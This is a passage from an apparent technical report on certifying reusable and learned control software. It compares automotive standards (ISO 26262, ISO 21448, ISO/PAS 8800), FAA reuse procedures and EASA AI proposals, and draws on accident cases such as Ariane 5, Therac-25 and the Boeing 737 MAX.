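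To resolve the mismatch, the supplier could retrain the controller with images from a higher camera and adapt it to slower steering, but it would then have to repeat its tests and reissue the manual. Alternatively, the van maker could mount the camera lower and fit a faster steering motor. It could also lower the camera but keep the slow steering, and make a new analysis for a narrower use. At 80 km/h, the same steering angle moves the van sideways more slowly, so in this simple model k falls to about 1.85 and k·τ to 1.1. The van maker would still have to show on the road that a fully loaded van stays in its lane in a side wind. If none of these options works, the part is unsuitable for the van.

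An assumption can also become false later. If the van maker removes the driver, nobody can steer back, and controllability changes from C2 to C3. The sum rises to 10 and the hazard needs ASIL D, although the controller, camera and steering are the same. The supplier's development evidence reaches only ASIL C, so more accurate steering wouldn't solve this.

Intertek, which sells consulting on the subject, reports that most integration problems with such parts come from violated assumptions rather than technical failures, and that companies often neglect the safety manual. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because the van maker bought the part partly to save work, and would still have to read a supplier's document closely enough to notice 0.3 seconds of extra steering delay.

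Generic parts also tend to contain functions that a given customer doesn't want. According to ZVEI, ISO 26262 allows these if the integrator can ensure that they stay deactivated. An engineer can find and disable such a function in ordinary software, but a trained network has no separate piece of code for, say, following an exit lane. The van maker would therefore have to stop the unwanted behaviour from outside the network.

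### Hazards without a fault

Nothing in the van has malfunctioned. The camera delivers clear pictures, the steering performs as its maker specified, and the network computes exactly what it learned. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so a second standard, ISO 21448, was published in 2022 to cover hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. This field is called *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF).

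*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) illustrates this with a cruise control whose radar has a narrow field of view. It works well on a straight road. On a bend, the radar detects a slower car ahead too late for the vehicle to brake in time to avoid a collision. The narrow view is a *functional insufficiency*, and the slower car on the bend is the *triggering condition* that makes it dangerous.

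ISO 21448 can treat a part as hazardous even when ISO 26262 does not. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm analysed a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable motorways. It counts as Level 2 automation because the driver must still supervise it. If the perception software wrongly judges a road suitable, drivers may let go when they should be steering. The ISO 26262 fault analysis classed unintended activation as QM (quality management only), since the driver remains responsible. The ISO 21448 (SOTIF) analysis rated the same hazard S2 for severity and C2 for controllability, which was enough to require a closer look at the remaining risk. The researchers assumed for their example that this risk was too high and added a requirement for different kinds of sensing to confirm that the car was on an approved road. A supplier who skipped the SOTIF analysis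 because of the QM rating would have missed the hazard.

ISO 21448 has its own version of the out-of-context part. Conrad and Schildbach applied it to a trajectory planner, which is much closer to a robot controller than a microcontroller is. The planner, which is not a learned model, solves an optimisation problem every 50 milliseconds to choose the car's path for the next six seconds. They intended it for three products: a lane-centring system with cruise control, a lane-change assistant and a motorway pilot that drives without supervision.

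The written assumptions specify that the car drives on German motorways at up to 130 km/h, in winds below force 8 and at temperatures from −20 to +50 °C. It carries no roof rack and pulls no trailer, and its mass, centre of gravity and tyre properties stay within stated ranges. The software that follows the planned path may stray from it by at most 10 cm at speeds up to 30 km/h, 15 cm up to 80 km/h and 20 cm up to 130 km/h. The planner, in turn, must deliver each path within 30 milliseconds and keep it within the vehicle's capabilities. An integrator could measure most of these on a test track.

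Other assumptions are much harder to satisfy. Conrad and Schildbach assume that the map is always accurate and that the planner receives a complete list of nearby moving objects, with reliable predictions of their movements for six seconds. An integrator who could guarantee this for the motorway pilot would have solved much of the problem of automated driving. They also assume a finite number of vehicle types, all known during the planner's development. The planner can therefore be reused only in types of car its developers already knew about, whereas a seller of robot models hopes to supply them for robots that don't exist yet.

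UL 4600, a US standard for assessing the safety cases of autonomous products, also allows an assessor to examine an element out of context. The element's safety case depends on assumptions that the complete product has to satisfy.

### What training data add

A programmer can usually trace a rule in ordinary software to a written requirement. The behaviour of a learned model depends on the examples in its training data, including what they lack. The testing company UL Solutions gives the example of an animal species missing from the data. When such an animal steps onto the road, the model may overlook or misclassify it, even though the software has no bug.

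In 2017 the car industry had no standard for developing machine learning. Salay and colleagues, in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), recommended extending that standard to cover machine learning development and to permit machine learning only inside individual components. They argued that using a single network to turn sensor data into driving commands would rule out most established safety techniques. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles that complements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, now covers much of what they asked for on development. But developers of robot models have since moved towards the single-network design that Salay and colleagues wanted to exclude.

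*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, applies the specification to an example network that detects stop signs in a self-driving vehicle's camera images. The first safety requirement is that the network must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres.

That distance depends on the vehicle, because Hawkins derives it from the maximum speed and the braking performance on a bad road. He doesn't give the calculation, but a vehicle at 80 km/h that takes 0.8 seconds to react and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 80 metres to stop. A heavier vehicle that brakes at only 3 m/s² needs about 100 metres. The network would then have to recognise signs from farther away, where they look smaller, because of a change in braking performance that it neither senses nor controls.

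Hawkins next translates the vehicle-level requirements into a score that developers can measure. The network must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across specified levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and obstruction. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and reflects missed signs, false detections and errors in locating a sign within the image.

The requirements for the training data follow from these. The images must represent what the vehicle's camera will record, given its type and mounting position, and the signs must be ones found on British roads. Such conditions could otherwise remain hidden in a learned controller. Writing them down lets an integrator compare them with the actual vehicle.

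The example also shows how easily developers can move data and models between vehicles with little justification. The roughly 52,000 images come from Germany and from a different camera. Hawkins accepts them because the two cameras perform comparably and have the same resolution, but he doesn't return to the mounting position. He has the developers remove signs that Britain doesn't use, but this doesn't add any British signs missing from the German images. Training starts from a network used in an autonomous truck, on the grounds that the two vehicles encounter similar enough driving scenes, though a truck's camera may sit much higher than a car's. Since the developers retrain the network and test it again, reusing it is probably a reasonable way to save computing time. Its earlier use in the truck would be weak evidence for skipping those tests.

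Testing then finds the limits of the trained network. In simulated haze, the selected model keeps its score above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. Hawkins suggests that if this range doesn't cover the fog in which the vehicle is supposed to operate, the developers could go back to the people responsible for the whole vehicle and agree on a limit, which would become another condition on where the vehicle may drive. His example goes through the process only once, but a real project would repeat it many times.

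### What existing certificates cover

At least one company, Helm.ai, has obtained a certificate for AI driving software developed out of context. According to *Helm.ai Announces Level 3 Urban Perception System with ISO 26262 Components*, UL Solutions certified components of Helm.ai's camera-based perception system to ASIL B(D) for "Level 2+" vehicles. "Level 2+" is an industry label for the more capable systems that a driver still supervises. The certificate confirms that vehicle makers can integrate these components as the safety manual prescribes. Helm.ai doesn't name the components.

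The notation B(D) refers to a rule that lets a designer divide an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent parts, each developed to ASIL B. A vehicle maker that needs ASIL D therefore has to provide the other part and show that a single cause can't disable both. It also remains responsible for the decisions based on what the cameras detect, for the steering and brakes, and for testing the complete vehicle. ISO 26262 doesn't cover how well a system performs when nothing is broken, so the certificate doesn't include the rate at which the software misses pedestrians.

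Readers can easily take such a certificate to cover more than it does. Helm.ai also sells the perception system for Level 3, where the car drives itself until it prompts the driver to take over, but its announcement limits the certified components to Level 2+. The trade journalist Burnett reported in *Honda-backed Helm.ai unveils camera-vision-only AV stack* that the whole product was certified for both levels. A vehicle maker relying on that report would contradict itself in its safety case about whether the driver is assumed to be watching the road.

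Other certificates in this field mostly cover something other than a driving model:

- NVIDIA holds an ASIL D certificate for DriveOS 6.0, the operating system on which driving software runs, and for its development process.
- The Chinese car maker Geely received the first certificate under ISO/PAS 8800, and SGS's *Geely Auto Awarded First Global ISO/PAS 8800:2024 AI Safety Certification* (2025) describes it as covering the company's safety process.
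- TÜV Rheinland (2026) issued its own first certificate under that specification for the management processes of a Dongfeng development centre.
- Mobileye, which makes driving systems for other companies' cars, obtained a recommendation from the inspection company TÜV SÜD for its safety management system for driverless vehicles, as Mobileye (2026) reports.

Apart from the certification of DriveOS itself, which is a product, these support only process claims.

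The chip-design company Synopsys announced the first *product* certificate under ISO/PAS 8800 in March 2026. According to *World First* (Suriyanarayanan, 2026), it covers a circuit design that protects data travelling between a vehicle's sensors and computers. The circuit has to keep the data authentic and deliver them on time, and its designers can specify both requirements completely without knowing the car. It is therefore much easier to certify separately than a model that steers. None of the certificates listed here, including Helm.ai's, covers a learned model that decides how a vehicle moves.

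The third edition of ISO 26262 will probably make such certificates easier to write. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) gave 2027 as the expected publication year. The Chinese version of that article, *ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容*, lists planned changes that include adapting the software part of the standard to machine learning, adding guidance on training data and aligning the text with ISO/PAS 8800. A twelve-week ballot on the drafts began on 14 October 2026. ISO (2026) still describes Part 10 as purely informative and excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems, so the other standards will continue to cover how well a learned controller drives when nothing is broken.

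For a robot maker, a certificate from the car industry would only be a starting point. The term "safety element out of context" belongs to ISO 26262, but standards for machinery and industrial equipment have similar arrangements for pre-certified parts. Intertek gives the example of a car microcontroller reused in a robot controller. The robot's maker has to recheck the assumptions and rewrite the safety case, and may have to recalculate the failure figures under the other standard. A controller's old assumptions could be false from the start. The hospital base has no driver holding a wheel, so its maker couldn't reuse an integrity level that depended on one.

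## How aviation accepts software for reuse in other aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can accept a piece of software in writing, so that other companies may build it into other aircraft without the FAA examining it all over again. The car industry leaves this job to suppliers and private assessors. *Reusable Software Components* (2004), an FAA advisory circular usually called AC 20-148, sets out the procedure, and the FAA still lists it as active. An advisory circular describes one acceptable way of meeting the regulations, and companies may propose others.

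Before 2004, no procedure let a supplier reuse accepted evidence directly in another company's project. If a supplier had software in an approved aircraft and wanted to sell it to a second customer, it had to either resubmit all its documents and repeat the work, or trace the earlier approval and argue that it still held.

### Credit for each objective

The circular builds on DO-178B, a 1992 standard from the industry body RTCA. DO-178B assigns each piece of airborne software a level according to the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for none. The more severe the effect, the more *objectives* the developer must meet in planning, writing and testing the software. Most objectives concern whether the developer built the software correctly from its requirements. Each aircraft's safety assessment covers whether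 those requirements suit that aircraft.

For every objective, the developer of a reusable component states whether it seeks full, partial or no *credit*, and lists its assumptions, its evidence and the work left for the integrator. Under the FAA's definition, credit is partial at most if the integrator has anything left to do, even when the developer has completely specified the remaining work. An integrator that does not satisfy the assumptions for an objective gets no credit for it.

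Suppose a company sells a small library that smooths altitude readings by averaging the last ten. It developed the library on a computer that receives 20 readings a second. Part of its table might look like this:

| Objective | Credit | Assumption | Left to the integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code follows the coding standard | Full | Nobody alters the source code | Nothing |
| Program is compatible with the target computer | Partial | Same processor, compiler and compiler options | Timing and memory checks on its own computer |
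| Tests cover the requirements | Partial | 20 readings a second | Tests of the complete software, at its own input rate |
| Software requirements comply with system requirements | None | None | The whole objective |

A helicopter maker now installs the library on a computer that receives only five readings a second. The unchanged code still follows the coding standard, but the ten readings it averages now cover a longer period, so the average lags by 0.9 seconds instead of 0.225. In a climb at 10 metres per second, the reported altitude is 9 metres too low, compared with about 2 metres before. An autopilot that relied on this value would correct late, as the robot hand did when its camera images arrived late.

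Two steps in the circular guard against this kind of mistake. The developer must analyse how the component's behaviour could harm its users, including through delayed data, and the integrator must confirm that each assumption holds. Both steps depend on the developer having noticed that the input rate matters.

### What the developer cannot finish alone

The FAA warns integrators that a reusable component is unlikely to satisfy every objective of DO-178B. It lists checks that a developer typically can't complete without the customer's system:

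- Integration tests, first of the component with the other software and then of all the software on the actual hardware.
- Analyses of timing and memory, including the stack, where a program keeps its temporary data.
- Analysis of *data coupling* and *control coupling*, meaning the ways in which one component depends on another's data or affects when and how another runs.
- Tests that cover the requirements, and robustness tests with unexpected or out-of-range inputs.
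- Checks that the mechanisms which protect one piece of software from another work.
- Tests of the particular installation: on the bench, on the ground and in flight, with test pilots and human factors specialists judging the effects on the flight deck.

The integrator would discover the slow altitude readings during these checks. For a robot controller, the equivalent checks would cover most of what the three buyers in the opening example wanted to know, such as how the hospital base brakes with a full load.

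The developer can withhold its source code and design description from the customer by putting them in escrow, where a third party holds them under agreed conditions, as long as the FAA can inspect them. A supplier of robot models would probably welcome a similar arrangement, since it could let an authority examine the supplier's training records while keeping them from customers who might also be competitors.

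### What the acceptance letter promises

The FAA writes an acceptance letter for a component only after it has approved a product or piece of equipment that uses it. The developer, the first customer and the FAA must agree beforehand that the component will be reusable, partly because the first project will probably cost more. The first customer therefore helps pay for evidence that mainly benefits later customers, and may want a discount.

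The letter names the exact version, the first system it ran in, its software level, its limitations and its known problems. It also records the developer's assumptions and summarises the first integrator's extra work. If the next integrator uses the same version within those limits, and nobody identifies a new concern about safety, installation, operation, function or performance, the FAA need not review the component's data again. The letter typically emphasises that acceptance in one project is not approval in another. The next applicant must still evaluate the component in its own aircraft and show that the complete software meets every applicable objective.

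Acceptance for reuse takes the form of a conditional claim, with written assumptions that each integrator has to satisfy, but its content is closer to the process claim because it mostly concerns how the developer specified, built and tested the software. The FAA also relies on at least one real installation to expose problems, so the software is not quite certified before anyone knows which machine it will run on. A robot authority that copied the procedure would approve a controller in its first robot before accepting it for reuse in a second.

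A letter also covers only one version. Any change to the component ends its accepted status, and the companies involved have to analyse the effects and obtain acceptance again as part of a project. The circular gives rough signs that a change may threaten safety, such as a timing margin that falls below 10% or a memory margin that falls below 5%. Suppose a computer runs all its software every 20 milliseconds and needs 17 milliseconds to do so, which leaves a margin of 15%. If a new version of one component takes 1.5 milliseconds longer, the margin falls to 7.5%, and the FAA would count the change as a possible threat to safety even if every calculation were correct.

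An integrator that modifies the component without the developer's help becomes responsible for meeting all the applicable objectives. The same rule would matter for robot models. Customers can adapt Google DeepMind's On-Device 2 model to a new robot, but if the adaptation changes the model's weights, the result is a different component under the FAA's rule, and the integrator would be responsible for a model whose original training it never saw.

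### Sharing reports of problems

After approval, the FAA requires the developer to keep a list of every company that buys or uses the component, and to agree with those companies on a process for sharing reports of problems in service. Integrators report problems to both the developer and the authority that granted the letter. Before reusing the component, a new customer has to investigate its service record, and the authority examines that record too.

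A component may lose its reusable status if the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, an order to correct an unsafe condition, on any system that contains it. The developer must also maintain the data needed for later changes, so that aircraft can still be supported if the developer goes out of business. Robot makers have good reason to copy these rules even if they adopt nothing else from the procedure. If one model runs in a hundred kinds of machine, the first company to see a dangerous fault will probably be a customer, which would have no reason to contact the makers of the other 99 without such rules.

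### Which software has qualified

The FAA names software libraries, operating systems and communication protocols as potential reusable components. Actual examples include a voice coder that compresses speech for digital transmission, which the FAA accepted for specific hardware, and platform-independent chart software from the navigation company Jeppesen. Neither closes a control loop. A garbled message or a wrong chart can be dangerous, but the software's output affects the aircraft's movement only through a pilot's actions.

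The FAA doesn't appear to publish a list of its letters, so it is hard to rule out that one covers software that steers an aircraft. The FAA's definition of a reusable component would allow this, since it includes any collection of software, even a specific system function. But engineers can specify what the named candidates, such as a communication protocol, must do without knowing how quickly the aircraft rolls, and they can't do that for a flight controller.

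DO-178C replaced DO-178B in 2011, but the circular still refers to the older standard throughout. If an applicant proposes a means of compliance other than DO-178B, the FAA decides whether the circular applies and whether other guidance is needed. The circular's basic approach also suits DO-178C, which uses objectives and software levels too. A supplier would still want the FAA's written agreement before building a business on reuse.

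### Several functions on shared computers

Aircraft makers traditionally gave each function its own computer. In *integrated modular avionics* (IMA), several functions share computers, which saves weight and wiring. These functions may include displays, navigation and even *fly-by-wire* flight controls, in which a computer passes the pilot's commands to the control surfaces electronically. The shared platform must keep the functions separate so that a faulty one can't take memory or processor time from another.

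RTCA's DO-297, from 2005, describes how to accept such a system in steps. The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013), also known as AC 20-170, adopts and supplements it:

1. The FAA accepts each *module*, such as a computing unit or an operating system.
2. It accepts each *application*, the software that performs a particular function.
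3. It accepts the complete IMA system, with the modules and applications working together.
4. It accepts the system as installed in the aircraft.

No step can finish before the steps it depends on. Companies may ask for acceptance letters, but the FAA issues them only for modules and applications. It does not allow acceptance of the complete system or its installation to be reused, so a second aircraft must repeat steps 3 and 4 even if all its parts have been accepted. This fits the case of the delivery van's lane-keeping controller, where the danger came from a combination that neither supplier had tested.

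Unlike the 2004 circular, AC 20-170 allows the FAA to issue a letter before it approves the aircraft if the component does not depend on how the system is integrated or installed. An operating system or a generic computing unit can meet that condition, but a controller is very unlikely to.

Even a change of computer can prevent straightforward reuse. DO-297 calls for accepted software to run on the "same target hardware" and serve the same operational use. A newer processor from the same family does not automatically qualify. The FAA acknowledges that chips become obsolete so quickly that the next customer will probably have different hardware. That customer must then document how it will show compliance again. Similarly, a unit that passed environmental tests for vibration in an aeroplane may need new ones for a helicopter, unless the integrator can justify the difference.

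The FAA can cancel a letter if the component contributed to an accident, or if someone discovers that its developer worked from wrong or incomplete requirements. Cancellation stops further reuse of that version until the developer has dealt with the cause, but it does not ground aircraft already flying with the component. If those aircraft need a correction, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive.

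Not every combination of approved parts is approved. An IMA system may hold many hardware and software components, each with several approved versions, and the FAA strongly recommends that the aircraft check the combination automatically. The check should detect incompatible versions and systems configured for the wrong aircraft model, and prevent departure until someone corrects the problem. A robot maker could cheaply add a similar check. On startup, the robot would compare its gripper, camera, motor software and controller with a list of approved combinations, and would not move unless they matched one.

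### Approving an article and approving its installation

Aviation also has an older way to approve equipment separately from an aircraft. A *technical standard order* (TSO) sets a minimum performance standard for one type of equipment, and a manufacturer can get authorisation for an article that meets it. Installing the article requires a separate approval, which the FAA grants as part of approving the aircraft or a modification to it.

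The FAA mentions a standard order for automatic pilots, which close a control loop, so aviation approves some controllers as articles. But an authorised autopilot still needs installation approval, because the same commands affect aircraft differently depending on their control surfaces, weight and speed. The robot equivalent would be an article approval for the supplier's model, followed by an installation approval for each maker that puts it in a machine.

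If an authorised article is highly integrated into the aircraft or otherwise depends on it, the FAA typically withholds the letter accepting its software for reuse until it has approved the installation. For integrated modular avionics (IMA), the FAA also refuses letters for authorised articles that have no identified aircraft or engine programme. A company that puts an authorised article without a letter into an IMA system, for a use outside the authorisation, must show by analysis or testing that the differences from the authorised use don't matter.

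The FAA lets a developer reuse evidence about how it built the software, and it accepts that an article can meet a standard before anyone chooses an aircraft. However, it does not accept either finding as proof of how the article behaves once installed, which is the point that matters most for a robot controller.

### New rules for learned components

All of this assumes that engineers can trace code back to requirements, which they can't do with a learned model. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing a standard for such models since 2019. SAE will publish it as ARP6983 and EUROCAE as ED-324.

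SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA based on the seventh draft, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. SAE's first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), ARP6983 / ED-324 was still a draft on 2 October 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December.

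The draft calls the learned part a *machine learning constituent*. It consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run, and developers assure them as a single unit. Including the data processing is sensible because changing how the software crops camera images may change how the aircraft behaves, even if the model stays the same. The constituent can contain several pieces of software and hardware, or be one part of an otherwise ordinary piece of software.

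The standard's first edition covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It goes no higher than level C, so developers can't use it if the aircraft's hazard analysis requires level A or B. *Reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, has to wait for a second edition. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis by June 2027 of what the standard lacks for that technique.

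A robot arm policy that copies human demonstrations would arguably count as supervised learning. Many walking controllers learn by reinforcement in simulation, so the humanoid would fall outside the scope. The limit on levels would probably exclude more controllers than the limit on techniques, because a failure that can kill even a few people normally ranks above major on the aviation scale, and a strong arm can kill a person working next to it.

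In their draft, SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as performance at set thresholds with an accepted amount of error. This is reasonable if the thresholds come from the hazards of the whole aircraft, as the draft intends. Without that link, the definition would be weak. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, reproduced most of their table's advice correctly and still steered simulated aircraft into collisions. The draft leaves the surrounding system to existing aviation standards, so a developer whose machine-learning constituent met every threshold would still have to show that the aircraft was safe with it.

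*Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), which develops a compiler for neural network hardware, describes the development process as W-shaped. The first V covers the design and validation of the model, and the second covers its implementation and verification on the target hardware. Most of the first V might be reusable on another aircraft with the same requirements, but the second is specific to a particular computer, as are the timing and memory checks for ordinary software.

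### Europe's proposals

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing requirements that the industry standard is expected to help companies meet. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation that respond to the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and that reinforcement learning and generative models will come later. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

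The first proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Systems that may operate with little or no human intervention belong to a higher category, Level 3, also called "advanced automation". In June, EASA (2026) addressed that category in a draft concept paper, which also adds reinforcement learning and was open for comment until 12 August. A concept paper is guidance that prepares for future rules. The hospital base would be a Level 3 system if EASA regulated it, because nobody supervises each turn it makes.

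EASA's framework, like the industry draft, treats the learned part as a constituent with its own boundary. The developer must define the constituent's *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it is supposed to work. For the complete system, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that it performs safely and reliably within a declared operational domain. That evidence includes requirements, verification, robustness tests, in-service monitoring and data controls, and it needs a clear link to the aviation safety assessment. Authorities should ask what the system must not be used for, and whether the tests included abnormal conditions and edge cases.

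A declared domain serves much the same purpose as the car industry's assumptions of use, and it can fail in the same way. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds little guidance on how to define the domains. Developers will easily think of weather, lighting and airspace, but they may forget the camera's height or the delay in the actuators. The last two matter most for reuse because they are likely to change with every new aircraft.

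### Reused and pre-trained models

Developers rarely train a large model from scratch. They usually adapt one that somebody else has already trained on a broad collection of data. The committee's 2025 presentation offers no specific route for such models or for moving an approved constituent to another aircraft. It excludes learning in service, but this does not rule out these models, because a developer can adapt one and then freeze it before it enters service.

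The greater obstacle is providing evidence about the training data. EASA holds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process that produced it, and it suggests that authorities ask how developers selected, labelled and protected their datasets and whether these are representative. An avionics company that downloads a pre-trained model can provide this evidence for the few thousand images it added, but usually not for the millions used in pre-training.

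The FAA's escrow arrangement could help with this, because the original developer might open its records to the authority without handing them to the avionics company. But access wouldn't show that the data suit the new aircraft. For example, a network might have learned to recognise runways from the nose of an airliner, and a second company might want it for a small drone with a lower, wider-angled camera. The records could be complete and accurate and still contain no images like the ones its camera will capture. The second company would need new data and new tests, and if it retrained the network on that data, it would have a new component.

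It is also unclear whether a learned component could get one of the FAA's acceptance letters. AC 20-148 gives credit toward compliance with DO-178B, but a company that followed ARP6983 for its model would be relying on a different standard. The FAA would first have to decide whether its circular applied.

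## Accidents in which software met a machine it was not written for

An integrator can check only the conditions that the supplier thought to write down. Accident investigators have documented several cases in which an unwritten condition mattered. They also recorded which tests the engineers skipped and why skipping them seemed reasonable.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 30 seconds after lift-off, broke up and exploded. Its *inertial reference system*, which measured its motion and orientation, was practically the same as Ariane 4's, especially in its software. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a part of that software that Ariane 5 did not need.

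This part aligns the unit while the rocket stands on the pad, and its results mean nothing after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that, if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, the launch team could restart the countdown without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence, but its engineers kept the feature so that both rockets would have the same software, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

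The alignment software converts a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The developers had identified seven variables whose conversion might fail. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the velocity variable on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

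1. The number overflowed in the backup unit, which shut down, as its specification required after any software error.
2. The active unit, running the same program, shut down about 0.05 seconds later.
3. It sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data.
4. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of flight, the boosters separated, and the self-destruct system fired.

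The shutdown rule was based on the assumption that errors would come from random hardware faults. If such a fault struck each unit independently on one flight in a thousand, both would fail on only one flight in a million. But the two units ran copies of the same program on nearly the same data, so they overflowed together and the backup gave no protection.

The supplier could have exposed the fault on the ground by putting the unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals for the planned flight. Nobody ran this test, because the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The project also ran many closed-loop simulations of the complete flight, but it replaced the real units with software models, partly because the units counted as fully qualified on their own and partly because the test electronics could not reproduce their precision.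 The board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but still saw a definite risk in assuming that separate qualification, or previous use on Ariane 4, had validated the equipment for the new rocket.

A separate certificate for a robot controller would rest on the same two kinds of evidence. The board's remedy kept both. It called for a mandatory declaration of every critical device's limits, a search of the flight software for implicit assumptions, and closed-loop tests with as much real equipment as possible. In *Compositional Certification*, the computer scientist John Rushby similarly concludes from the accident that the description of a component's interface must include assumptions about the machine it controls, as well as the data it exchanges with other software.

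### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries. Its Canadian maker, AECL, had built two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, with a French company. Both were existing machines with a computer added for convenience. They could work without it, and they kept their hardware *interlocks*, which block dangerous operation whatever the software commands.

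*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection of earlier machines. A single programmer developed the new software from the Therac-6 software, which was begun in 1972. The new software also contained routines from the Therac-20, though AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know this.

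The Therac-25's software let several tasks use the same memory without properly coordinating them, so one task could act on a setting before another had finished changing it. This kind of error, called a *race condition*, contributed to two overdoses in Tyler, Texas. The Therac-20 contained the same error, but its interlocks prevented injuries, and nobody recognised the problem until after the Therac-25 accidents. The Therac-20's years of safe use had shown that the software was safe with the interlocks, but were weak evidence that it would be safe without them.

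AECL's 1983 safety analysis could not have revealed this, because it excluded programming errors on the assumption that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the number. Because of this confidence, AECL maintained after the first Tyler overdose in March 1986 that an overdose was impossible, and suggested an electrical problem at the hospital. A search found none. The machine returned to service on 7 April and overdosed another patient four days later.

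For each interlock it removed, AECL could have asked what would now prevent the same accident. It could also have recorded how often the interlocks on the Therac-20 intervened, and why, which might have exposed the software error years earlier. The eventual recall added hardware safeguards against software errors. Reuse was only one of several causes, as the software was also poorly documented and AECL had done little testing of its individual parts. But Leveson and Turner reject the idea that a long record of use makes software safe to transfer: "Safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used".

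### Boeing 737 MAX

The *Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System* (MCAS) lowers an aircraft's nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acts when the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, appears too high. Boeing had put a version of it on the KC-46, a military refuelling tanker, before using it on the 737 MAX. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* compares the two:

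| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors in use | At least two | One at a time |
| Response to a continuing high reading | One movement per activation | Repeated movements |
| Power to lower the nose | Limited, so easier to counteract | Stabiliser movement of up to 2.5 degrees |
| How the pilot stops it | Pulling back on the stick | A procedure for a runaway stabiliser |

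Boeing reused the tanker's function in the 737 MAX but not the safeguards that had limited it. The committee calls the two designs fundamentally different, so Boeing did not install the tanker's program unchanged. The 737 MAX version depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and respond in time.

MCAS also changed during development. The original 737 MAX version worked only at higher speeds and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A later review by aviation authorities found that nobody had updated the certification plans to describe the extension.

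On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, a faulty sensor gave a high angle-of-attack reading. MCAS activated more than 20 times as the pilots countered it, and the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. In March 2019, erroneous sensor data triggered MCAS again on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed and killed 157. The FAA's review of the aircraft (2022) listed reliance on a single sensor, the repeated commands and MCAS's authority over the stabiliser as separate safety issues.

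Boeing had seen signs of these problems. In a simulator in 2012, more than three years before the company quadrupled how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015, an employee asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. The following year, after a test pilot had trouble with repeated activations, an engineer wrote that a pilot could fight the system and end up with the stabiliser far out of position. Boeing shared neither the simulator result nor the concern about repeated activations with the FAA. A hazard analysis redone from the start after Boeing raised the limit would probably have shown the danger. A simulator trial would probably have shown it too, if it had combined a failed sensor, repeated activation and the full 2.5 degrees of movement, with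 airline crews who had never heard of MCAS.

For a robot controller, the equivalent of the 2.5 degrees may be a force or speed limit that the integrator sets in a configuration file. Changing that limit would leave the supplier's software identical, so a rule that covers only new software versions would not apply. A certificate would need to cap such values as well.

### Airbus A340

Parts designed for the same aircraft can also interact to cause an accident. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 with 311 people aboard was near the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London when one engine lost power. A second engine began to fail about ten minutes later. The tanks feeding both were empty, although more than 25,000 kg of fuel remained elsewhere in the aircraft. The crew opened valves that let the engines draw from other tanks, the second engine recovered, and the aircraft landed safely in Amsterdam.

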